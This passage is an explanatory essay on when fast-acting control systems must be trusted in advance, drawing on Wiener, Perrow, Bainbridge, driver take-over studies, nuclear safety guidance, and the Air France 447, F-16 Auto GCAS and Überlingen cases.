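# Trusting autonomous control systems when there is no time for human intervention

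## Why must machines that act too fast for people be trusted in advance?

A control system is equipment that measures a physical process and repeatedly adjusts it to keep it where it should be. Examples include household thermostats, autopilots, power station controllers, and the equipment that regulates temperature and pressure in chemical plants. Many of the processes they govern change slowly enough for a person to step in when something goes wrong. Others can go from normal operation to damage in seconds or less, so only the machine can act in time. An argument found in both engineering and the ethics of technology is that such machines must deserve trust before they act, because nobody can correct their mistakes in time. The argument is older than modern AI, and most of the machines it concerns are conventional automation running rules that engineers wrote.

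### The control loop and the people around it

Most control systems work by feedback. A sensor measures some quantity, such as the temperature of a room. A controller compares the reading with a target and computes a correction, an actuator (a valve, a motor, a switch) applies it, and the sensor measures again. A thermostat set to 20 °C turns the heater on when the reading is 18 °C and off once it climbs past 20 °C, so nobody has to watch it. But the loop corrects only what the sensor registers, and it works properly only within its operating envelope, the range of conditions for which its designers built and checked it. If the sensor falls off the wall and lands beside an open window in winter, the heater stays on however hot the rest of the room gets.

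An autonomous action is one that a machine selects and carries out without a person approving it first, so even a thermostat acts autonomously. The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis uses the word more narrowly in his Heidelberg Laureate Forum lecture, *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems?* He calls the thermostat automated and reserves "autonomous" for systems that, like a self-driving car, must perceive a changing environment, build a model of it, choose among conflicting goals and plan. The wider sense is more useful when the issue is time, because a simple switch opening at the wrong moment can be as irreversible as a sophisticated planner's mistake.

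People can have three roles in a control loop. A person can approve each action before it happens, supervise a controller that acts by itself and override it when she sees fit, or set the targets, limits and permitted responses beforehand and leave the loop to run. If an approver is late, nothing happens, which is harmless if the plant is steady and possibly disastrous if a fault is already growing. If a supervisor is late, the action is already complete. Someone who set the rules beforehand cannot be late, but she may have failed to foresee the situation. One plant may combine all three roles, with an operator who approves the start-up, supervises normal running and has no part in an emergency shutdown beyond having agreed to its limits.

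### When can a person still intervene?

Intervention has stages, and each takes time. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, work out the cause, decide what to do and do it. Then the process needs time to respond, because a valve that opens now may cool a vessel only minutes later. Together these make up the intervention time. Against it stands the time to harm, which runs from the start of a fault until nothing can prevent the damage any longer; process engineers use the related term "process safety time". A person can usefully intervene only if

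detection + diagnosis + decision + action + process response < time to harm

Suppose a hypothetical chemical reactor loses its cooling when it is 30 °C below its point of no return, the temperature above which the reaction produces heat faster than any cooling can remove it. If the contents warm by 2 °C a minute, the operators have 15 minutes to stop the rise. The alarm sounds after a rise of 4 °C, which takes 2 minutes. Diagnosis then takes 4 minutes, the decision 2, and starting the reserve cooling 1, and the cold water needs another 3 to take effect. The total is 12 minutes, so the operators save the vessel with 3 minutes to spare.

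If the same contents warm by 2 °C a second, the time to harm is 15 seconds, and the alarm uses up 2 of them, leaving 13. No operator could react fast enough to save the reactor, because the reserve cooling alone needs 3 minutes. A computer would fail for the same reason. Automation shortens the first four terms of the sum but not the last, which is the time the remedy takes to work. A process this fast therefore needs both a faster controller and a faster remedy, such as a chemical that stops the reaction when it enters the vessel.

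Even in the slow version, operators may have less time than it appears, because reactions that give off heat tend to speed up as they warm. If the heating rate starts at 2 °C a minute and doubles after every 10 °C, the first 10 °C take 5 minutes, the next 2.5 and the last 1.25. The total is 8.75 minutes, so the operators who needed 12 are too late. Dividing the margin by the current rate of change gives the time available only if the rate stays constant, and in a growing fault it often does not.

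### Wiener on slow people and missing information

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, author of *Cybernetics*, raised the problem of speed before a scientific audience in Chicago in December 1959. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) conceded that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they can build. But a machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, when criticism is too late to prevent the consequences. People may therefore be too slow to control a machine that they could control in theory. Wiener gave the example of a driver whose car may hit a wall before he can sense the danger and brake.

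Wiener then added that, because human action is itself a feedback process, a person must know when to act as well as have an action that would change the machine's course. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about his body's position. An operator with a working stop button but no timely picture of the process has the same problem. Wiener's most telling example is a slow process. The owner of an automatic bottle factory that runs for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier. In the terms of the inequality, detection took longer than the whole time to harm, so quick reflexes would not have helped.

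Wiener concluded that when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He was thinking mainly of learning machines. Programs of his day could beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and he feared that a machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival. An ordinary controller has a much narrower purpose, such as holding a vessel below a certain temperature, and the gap between what its engineers wanted and what they specified is usually smaller, but some gap remains. A thermostat by a window, for example, regulates the temperature of its sensor, as its makers intended, but this is not always what the householder wants.

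Wiener offered examples and analogies, not measurements, so his paper establishes that human control can fail in this way but not how often it does. He also held that difficulties arise whenever two controllers working on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster.

### Perrow on processes that cannot wait

The sociologist Charles Perrow attributed the lack of time in some processes to their design. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* summarises normal accident theory, which he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A system is tightly coupled when its steps cannot wait, must follow a fixed order and allow only one way of reaching the goal, and when it has little slack in materials, equipment or staff. Its only buffers are those the designers put in deliberately. Perrow lists nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical plants among the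 tightly coupled systems. A university is loosely coupled because it can replace an absent teacher and postpone or take back a bad decision. *Normal Accidents*, an entry about Perrow's book on the patient safety website PSNet, explains that a tightly coupled process, once in motion, must finish within a certain period. Another review of the book, titled *Book Review*, uses as its measure whether events are slow "on the scale of human thinking times".

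Perrow's kind of accident requires interactive complexity as well as tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the potential for small failures in different parts to combine in ways that no designer foresaw. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has more of it than an assembly line. At Three Mile Island four failures coincided, including one in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, the operators made matters worse by following their training, and more than half the core melted. According to Perrow, someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had the insight that saved the rest of the core. The operators had spent those two hours, a long time for a runaway reactor, trying to diagnose the problem.

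Perrow drew a dilemma from such cases. Tightly coupled systems need immediate responses fixed in advance, but unexpected interactions require people close to the equipment who are free to work out what is happening. An automatic system can provide the immediate response, but it doesn't help with combinations of faults that its designers failed to imagine. The theory therefore gives a reason to hand fast processes to machines, but also a reason to doubt that anyone can vouch for those machines completely.

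Perrow's own remedy was mostly for society to abandon the most dangerous systems, shrink them, or redesign them so that failures spread less readily, which in effect lengthens the time to harm. Designers can choose to some extent how tightly a system is coupled. Air traffic control, for example, became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. Perrow also came to think that he and others had overestimated how tightly coupled the world as a whole is, because the computer failures at the turn of the year 2000 stayed isolated. He still applied the theory to single, hard-wired systems such as one plant or one aeroplane, and he stressed that ordinary, preventable component failures cause far more accidents than unusual combinations of failures do.

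### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place, the case for trust in advance takes four premises.

1. People rely more and more on machines to control processes that can do serious harm.
2. In some of these processes the time to harm is shorter than the time a person needs to intervene.
3. Nobody can undo some of that harm afterwards.
4. People should not rely on a machine for a task of this kind unless they have good reason to expect that it will perform the task properly.

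Conclusion: for these tasks, people need that good reason before the machine acts.

The first three premises are empirical. Of these, growing reliance is most often asserted without figures. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024), a research agenda for software engineers, simply states that society's dependence on intelligent machines is growing. The conclusion depends little on this premise. If reliance were constant or shrinking, there would be fewer fast and dangerous machines in service, but the conclusion would still hold for each of them.

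The argument depends mostly on the premise that people have no time to intervene, which is true of some processes and not others. A reactor heating at 2 °C a second leaves them no time, but the same reactor heating at a steady 2 °C a minute does. Anyone who applies the argument to a given machine therefore needs to estimate both how quickly harm could occur and how quickly a person could respond. Irreversibility also varies from case to case. A needless shutdown that spoils a batch costs money, which the owner can earn back, whereas an explosion that kills a worker is final. Much also depends on whether the process has a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without harm. A stopped train is in a safe state, but Sifakis observes in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum lecture that a stopped car may not be, since halting in the middle of overtaking on a two-way road makes things worse. Where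 a machine can reach a safe state quickly, "performing properly" may mean only reaching that state, which is much easier to check than all of the machine's normal behaviour.

The fourth premise is a norm, so no observation could confirm it, though few people would reject it. Its weak spot is the phrase "good reason", which leaves open how much evidence is enough and who must have it. The premise also omits the option of refusing such a process or slowing it down, which belongs to the question of who approves it. The words "before the machine acts" follow from the premise about time. People can start a slow process with modest evidence, then watch and correct it. But when a process is fast, what they learn during an emergency comes too late to use in it, though it may help the next plant.

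### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The conclusion is about good reasons, but people usually state it with the word "trust", which covers at least three things. Reliance is behaviour, such as a passenger staying in her seat while an autopilot flies the plane. Trust is an attitude, which the passenger may or may not have. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify relying on a machine for a stated task under stated conditions, and it does not depend on how anyone feels.

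*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard review in the study of automation, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable to it. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system but does not guarantee that they will. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on. People can also rely on things they distrust. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of users who accept privacy policies they know to be unreasonable.

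Lee and See argue for calibrated trust, which matches what the machine can do. People misuse a machine when they trust it beyond its capability, and they leave good equipment idle when they trust it too little. The review describes both problems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene while a faulty navigation system took them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Calibration also has to be specific, because a person may be right to trust one mode of an autopilot but not another, and that trust may no longer be right once conditions change.

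The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had a whole day to act, and better-calibrated trust on the bridge might have saved the ship. When a process has a 15-second margin, the operator's calibration hardly matters during the fault because she has no time to act on it. Calibration matters earlier, among the people who decide to install the machine, set its limits and let others live beside it, but they are in a worse position to acquire it. Lee and See name three kinds of information on which trust can rest: the machine's performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers made it. Most users rely on performance. But dangerous faults are rare, so a machine may run smoothly for years without ever needing its protective function. Trust must therefore rest mainly on understanding the mechanism and knowing whether the task lies within the operating envelope.

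The conclusion requires justified trust, which is not quite the same as calibrated trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review of how researchers use the word "trust", reports that philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which fits the machine's real capability, from justified trust, which rests on adequate indications. A plant owner who buys an untested shutdown device because he likes the salesman, and happens to get a sound one, has well-grounded trust that isn't justified. Trust can also be justified but not well-grounded, as when thorough checks miss a hidden flaw. Since nobody can foresee which flaws will stay hidden, we can only ask the owner for justified trust beforehand, even though it doesn't guarantee the outcome.

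Some philosophers deny that machines are fit objects of trust. They often start from Annette Baier's 1986 argument, quoted in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025), that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill and not only on their dependable habits. In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) compares three accounts of trust. The first treats trust as a calculation that the other party will do as expected, the second as counting on their goodwill, and the third as counting on their commitment to doing what they ought. Ryan argues that an AI system can satisfy the first account, but that this account describes reliance rather than trust. The system cannot satisfy the other two because it has no feelings and is not responsible for its acts. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) similarly asks what it should mean "to feel betrayed by your car."

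Others disagree. *Beyond the algorithm* discusses an account by Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion, who hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations. On their view, a machine's functions can give it obligations, and trustworthiness doesn't require goodwill. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defends a broader everyday use of "trust", but grants that talk of trustworthy AI may encourage people to see the technology as human.

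For fast control systems, the dispute over trust is largely about wording. The argument works equally well with "justified reliance" in place of "trust", since none of its premises involves goodwill or the capacity to betray. Even so, Ryan has a practical worry that talk of trusting the machine can divert responsibility from the people who make and use it. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) addresses this by saying that people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. This distinction fits fast control systems well because a passenger or a plant's neighbour cannot inspect a controller, and the evidence reaches them, if at all, through engineers, test reports and inspectors. The engineers and inspectors can honour or betray that trust, and a court can hold them to account.

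People can have good reason to rely on a machine without feeling confident in it, as a nervous passenger does on a well-proven aircraft. Feeling confident about a device that nobody has checked is not a good reason to rely on it.

### How much trustworthiness does a task require?

To guide a decision, "good reason" needs a scale. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) criticizes the literature for paying little attention to what an application is for and how critical it is, and finds that even a German specification that sorts systems into high and low risk does not go far enough.

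In his Heidelberg Laureate Forum lecture, Sifakis proposes a simple rule for when a system may take over a task. Each task has a degree of criticality, which depends on how severe the consequences of failure would be, not on who or what performs it. Each system has a degree of trustworthiness, which engineers express as probabilities, such as the probability of failure per hour of operation. He plots both on a scale from 0 to 1 and calls the diagonal, where they are equal, the "automation frontier". A system may take over a task if its trustworthiness is at least equal to the task's criticality. He says civil aircraft must have no more than about one failure in a billion flight hours, or roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying, and adds with some irony that the audience should not ask how anyone computes this.

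No instrument can measure a task's criticality as 0.8, and the figure for aircraft is a convention that manufacturers support with arguments. Designers can use the diagram to rank cases and to remember that a controller good enough for a greenhouse may not be good enough for a reactor. They cannot use it to determine how good a controller must be for a new kind of task.

Under the scheme, a machine must also be more reliable when people have less time to correct its errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that a controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and a supervisor with time to act catches 99 such errors in 100. Together they let one through in 100,000 hours. If the process speeds up until the supervisor can catch none, the task is exactly as critical as before, but the controller must be a hundred times more reliable to keep the plant as safe. The demand for trust in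 advance comes largely from this need to replace the reliability that human correction used to provide.

Sifakis doubts that learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation rather than from rules written by engineers, can supply the evidence needed to trust them in advance. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), he says that safety-critical tasks require a failure rate of around one in 100 million hours, ten times laxer than his figure for aircraft, and that AI components cannot currently achieve even that. Trust in traditional systems, he writes, rests on evidence: provable properties, tolerance of faults and known limits. Neural networks allow only testing, which can reveal defects but cannot prove there are none. Sifakis had argued in *Autonomous Systems* (2018) that autonomous systems make existing standards for critical equipment obsolete, because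 those standards demand conclusive evidence from a rigorous design method. He says people should not deploy a system when trust is essential and nobody can verify the properties on which that trust depends, and he does not call for a lower standard.

One objection to such a strict rule is that the alternative may be worse. In the reactor that heats by 2 °C a second, a shutdown device that works nine times out of ten is far better than an operator who can never act in time, so it is worth fitting. But that doesn't justify running the reactor, because one cooling failure in ten would still end in an explosion, and an owner with nothing better can decline to start the reaction.

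## How quickly can people take over?

The most thorough measurements of how quickly people take over from a machine come from experiments with cars, where an automated driving system hands control back to a driver who may have been reading or watching a film. Drivers in these experiments usually touch the controls within about three seconds. Understanding the situation and steadying the machine can take much longer, and even trained professionals sometimes fail to do it.

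### Taking back the wheel of a car

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. In each study the car drove itself until it issued a warning or a hazard appeared. The driver then had to notice the signal, understand it, choose a response, return her hands and feet to the controls, and steer or brake. Experimenters sometimes measure how long the driver takes to look back at the road or put her hands on the wheel. They usually measure take-over time, which runs from the warning or hazard to the first braking, steering or button press.

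The studies gave 520 average take-over times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The times depended heavily on the task. Drivers who only had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while the slowest group, which had a 60-second countdown, took almost 20 seconds.

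Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, and surrounding traffic added about half a second. Drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with nothing else to do. Age had no consistent effect. In a separate experiment, Zhang found that moving the arms back into driving position took longer than perceiving and processing the warning.

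But take-over time only measures how long the driver takes to make a first movement. Many laboratories stop timing once the steering wheel has turned two degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of the way, so a driver who swerves into the next lane can score as well as one who steers neatly round the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues warn that a short time may even indicate danger, because people respond fastest when a crash is close. Several of the studies found that drivers under time pressure or heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered violently. One earlier review concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds' notice to take over successfully, and another considered 10 seconds adequate. These figures are closer to the time a safe recovery takes, but neither measures how long the car takes to become steady again.

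The average of 2.72 seconds also leaves out drivers who never responded, which happened in some experiments. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove under several conditions, and people respond faster with repetition. However, some participants may have responded less urgently than they would on a road, because a simulator crash hurts nobody. Even a perfectly measured average would be a poor guide to the risk of a crash, which depends on rare, very slow responses, such as that of a driver who has fallen asleep.

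Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency handovers. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that 26 men and women aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task, and needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. At that speed a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers responded more slowly and less consistently when they had a second task. They advise designers to allow for the whole range of times, not just the average, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

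A driver who takes 25 seconds to take over when nothing is wrong could probably do it sooner in an emergency. In the pooled studies, drivers took an average of 3.95 seconds when the situation was not urgent and 2.25 seconds when it was. Some of the delay is therefore a choice. People check their mirrors and settle into their seats if they have time. Car designers still have to allow for slow responses, since a slow driver may also be confused or ill.

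### Thirty minutes in a nuclear control room

Nuclear engineers make a far more cautious assumption about people. When they analyse a possible reactor accident, they must decide how soon to "credit" the operators, meaning to count on their help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives the current international guidance in the revised edition of its safety guide *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*. It says that a conservative analysis should not credit the operators' diagnosis or first actions until a specified time has passed, for example at least 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. It expects designers to justify and validate the figure for their own reactor.

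Until that time is up, the automatic safety systems must shut the reactor down, remove the heat that the fuel still gives off, and keep any release of radioactive material within limits, all without help from operators. After that, analysts may assume that operators act correctly only if they can show that the course of the accident allows it and that the staff have suitable procedures, training and information. Some countries also assume that an operator makes an additional error during the recovery. For milder disturbances, the guide is less strict and lets a realistic analysis use realistic estimates of how fast operators act.

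Half an hour is about 660 times the average driver's take-over time, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The driving figure describes what people did, usually when the hazard was obvious. The nuclear figure is a design margin that keeps the plant safe even if nobody does anything useful for half an hour, and it includes time for diagnosis, which most driving experiments make easy. The operators at Three Mile Island would have needed longer, since they were still looking for the cause after two hours. They also made mistakes early on, which a rule that gives no credit for early action does not prevent.

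### How automation makes the rescue harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people who supervise machines may be slow to intervene. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. They leave her the tasks they do not know how to automate, and expect her to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

An operator's skill fades when she stops controlling the plant by hand. Studies of process operators showed that experienced people could move a plant to a new setting smoothly with very few actions, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years only watching may control the plant like a beginner. She also has to take over just when something is wrong with the process, which demands more skill than usual. Her knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall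 best what they use often. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

The supervisor also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way, so her first decisions rest on very little information. This is one reason to think a long allowance like the nuclear one is sensible.

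Automation therefore removes the easy parts of the job and can make the hard parts harder. As the machine improves, the operator gets less practice, so Bainbridge thought that the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training. Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies and on observations of industry, and it doesn't measure how fast skills decline. A later review of three fields, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

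Operators are also valuable because they can adapt. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat variation in human performance as a fault to control with training, procedures, design and automation, although few of these remedies would work if people couldn't adapt. Bainbridge had already pointed out that procedures cannot cover every situation, so plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when no instruction applies.

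### Noticing that the machine is wrong

People can take over only after they notice that they need to. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automatic system does or recommends without checking it, makes them less likely to notice. But people can miss errors even when they try to check. According to vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cites, including work Mackworth published in 1950, even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

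A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a pump is slowly losing power, the controller may open a valve a little further each day to keep the flow constant. The flow reading stays normal until the valve is fully open. The controller can then no longer compensate, and the flow drops. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual movements of this kind and fail obviously.

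Checking a computer's decisions as it makes them is harder still. If a company installed the computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the supervisor can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. In an experiment Ephrath reported in 1980, performance got worse with computer assistance, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

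The driving studies give a rough idea of how long it takes to notice a problem. Drivers who received a request to take over responded 0.58 seconds sooner on average than drivers who had to spot the problem themselves. The real delay is probably longer, because this comparison leaves out drivers who never responded. People in a take-over experiment can also guess that something is going to happen, and expecting a request made drivers about half a second faster.

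### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's civil aviation investigators, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 universal time.

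| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One copilot says "I have the controls" and soon pulls the nose up |
| 5 s | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 s | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The left-hand airspeed display is correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds, while the pilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
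| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, and everyone on board dies |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. This crew took over almost at once by the standard of the driving experiments. But the aircraft left its safe range of flight within the first minute, and they never recovered control. According to the BEA, about two minutes after the disconnection only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation well could perhaps still have saved the aircraft.

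The investigators considered the crew's initial surprise normal. They attributed the pilot's excessive first pull on the controls to shock and a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude, but found it harder to explain why he kept pulling. The crew noticed that the autopilot was off before they noticed the false airspeeds that had made it disconnect. The message screen listed several consequences but not the cause, and another alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

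Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. The pilot may have thought that the aircraft was flying too fast, or that it could not stall at all. In normal operation the flight software protects against stalls, but the loss of airspeed data had switched it to a mode without that protection. The investigators also think he probably followed the flight director, a display that guides the pilot in pitching the aircraft and that at times showed nose-up commands. If so, he relied on a misleading automatic display while disregarding a correct automatic warning. The warning later became confusing because it stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was deep in the stall, and started again after the pilot finally pushed the nose down.

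The safety model for airliners assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a stall warning within a few seconds, using skills that most of them had rarely needed since basic training. In this case two copilots, later joined by their captain, did not identify the stall in more than four minutes. When the BEA studied earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings, it found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant, and that none had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Those crews survived, so missing the manoeuvre doesn't explain the crash by itself, and the long climb with the nose held up matters more.

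### Can training, displays or earlier warnings gain time?

Training and better displays can shorten the part of the takeover time that depends on the person. In the pooled driving studies, people responded one second faster the second time they had to take over. But the second attempt came in the same session or repeated the same scenario, so they may have been faster largely because they knew what to expect.

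Training saves the most time when the real fault resembles the exercise. All three pilots of Air France 447 had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous six months. But the exercise had not included the stream of error messages they met over the Atlantic, and crews practised the emergency manoeuvre at low altitude. The BEA says that false airspeeds appear in too many ways for training to cover them all. Bainbridge had noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, although instructors can teach general problem-solving strategies.

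The evidence on displays is mixed. Drivers who heard or felt a warning responded 1.41 seconds sooner than drivers who only saw one, though this result comes from only a few studies. Warnings that also showed where the hazard was did not make drivers faster, but they may have helped them choose a better response, which take-over time does not measure. On Air France 447, a clearer message might have spared the crew much of the work of diagnosing the problem. A check designed to detect events such as icing in several probes had caused the flight software to change mode, but no display showed this to the crew. The noise in that cockpit suggests that adding more alarms is no substitute for such a message.

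The driving studies more strongly support warning people earlier, which gives them more time. In experiments that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, drivers with 3 seconds until the automation reached its limit took 1.14 seconds on average to take over, and drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04. The spare time grew from 1.86 to 3.96 seconds. Drivers used about half of the extra 4 seconds, but this time was not simply wasted, because longer notice also went with better take-overs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineers should work on longer-range sensors, since new kinds of alert may bring only small gains. Setting a chemical plant's alarm further below the danger limit can also give operators more time, but it risks more false alarms.

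An earlier warning is possible only if the fault shows some sign before it becomes dangerous. Bainbridge held that failures that develop within a few seconds without any such sign need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the process should not be built. For somewhat slower failures, she proposed that the machine carry out the actions a person has no time for and that a highly practised operator do the rest.

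## What do aircraft do without waiting for the pilot?

Some aircraft already have automatic systems of the kind Bainbridge wanted for failures that develop within seconds. A few of these systems take the controls, while others only give instructions that the pilot must carry out. A system on the F-16 fighter has saved a dozen pilots, but an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. All the systems described here run rules that engineers wrote, and learned components would raise further approval problems.

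### A fighter that pulls itself up

A pilot can fly a working aircraft into the ground because she is disoriented, absorbed in a target, or unconscious from the forces of a hard turn. Such crashes, called controlled flight into terrain, account for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Older collision-avoidance systems on fighters mostly relied on the pilot to respond to a warning. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* argues that any further large reduction in accidents requires a system that takes control, flies clear of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

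The Air Force began fitting its F-16s with Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, in September 2014. The computer projects the aircraft's path from its position and velocity and compares it with a stored digital map of the terrain. Doby (2014) explains in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* that if a crash is imminent, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up without any action by the pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says the recovery starts "at the last instant".

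An invented example shows how late an automatic system can act. A fighter with its wings level is diving towards flat ground at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second, so it loses 125 metres of height every second. Levelling out at five times the force of gravity takes about 210 metres of height. With a safety margin of 50 metres, the pull-up has to begin 260 metres above the ground, about 2 seconds before impact. A warning to a pilot who takes 3 seconds to respond would have to come 375 metres higher, about 5 seconds before impact. Many such warnings would be false alarms, because a pilot on a low attack run may properly still be diving at that point. The automatic system doesn't need those 3 seconds, so it can wait until almost no pilot would still be diving on purpose.

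The developers of the collision-avoidance system ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. A system built only to avoid the ground would pull up early and often, which could ruin an attack, put the aircraft in the path of another, or lead pilots to switch the system off. By ranking collision avoidance last, the developers accepted some crashes the system could have prevented in exchange for very few unwanted pull-ups.

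The designers limited unwanted pull-ups mainly by making the system act late, and they tested for them. In 1998 a team flew more than 350 test manoeuvres in 29 flights, partly to find out where the system might interfere with ordinary tactical flying. A later series of 103 flights, which ended in 2010, produced 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which operates many of the Air Force's fighters. The pilot can also override the system, as Defence Blog notes, but in a genuine emergency she would rarely have time to decide whether to.

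Some of the resistance came from engineers. In Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, Mark Skoog of NASA recalls that flight-control specialists objected that nobody had ever done this before. Fighter pilots were easier to persuade. They told him that if they had only split seconds left, they obviously didn't understand what was going on, and the aircraft should take them "out of the loop".

AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, though its page is undated and the total may have risen. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in the first save, the system pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing attack a split second before it would have hit the ground. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes another save, in which the pilot had passed out. Counting saves always requires judging what would have happened without the system,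 but there is little doubt when an unconscious pilot is diving at the ground. AFRL, the system's developer, also estimates that it can prevent 98 percent of F-16 crashes of this kind. A count of saves cannot confirm that estimate, because it leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

The method suits fighters because one manoeuvre, rolling upright and pulling up hard, nearly always works for them. A heavy transport climbs too slowly to clear every ridge and may have to turn instead. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, a thesis on heavy aircraft, therefore tested software that chose among three or five escape paths. Such software is harder to check because it can pick the wrong path as well as the wrong moment to act.

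### Two instructions at Überlingen

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is designed to stop airliners hitting each other, but it usually leaves the flying to the pilots. It uses radio signals from nearby aircraft to estimate their distance and height. It first announces the traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Its calculations assume that a pilot begins to respond within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if TCAS strengthens an instruction she is already following.

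On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter carrying two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs what followed. TCAS alerted both crews to the traffic 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, an air traffic controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. His message took almost eight seconds. Just as it ended, 36 seconds before the collision, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend.

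The Boeing's captain followed TCAS. The Tupolev's pilot had already pushed the nose down and kept descending. A copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order to descend. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

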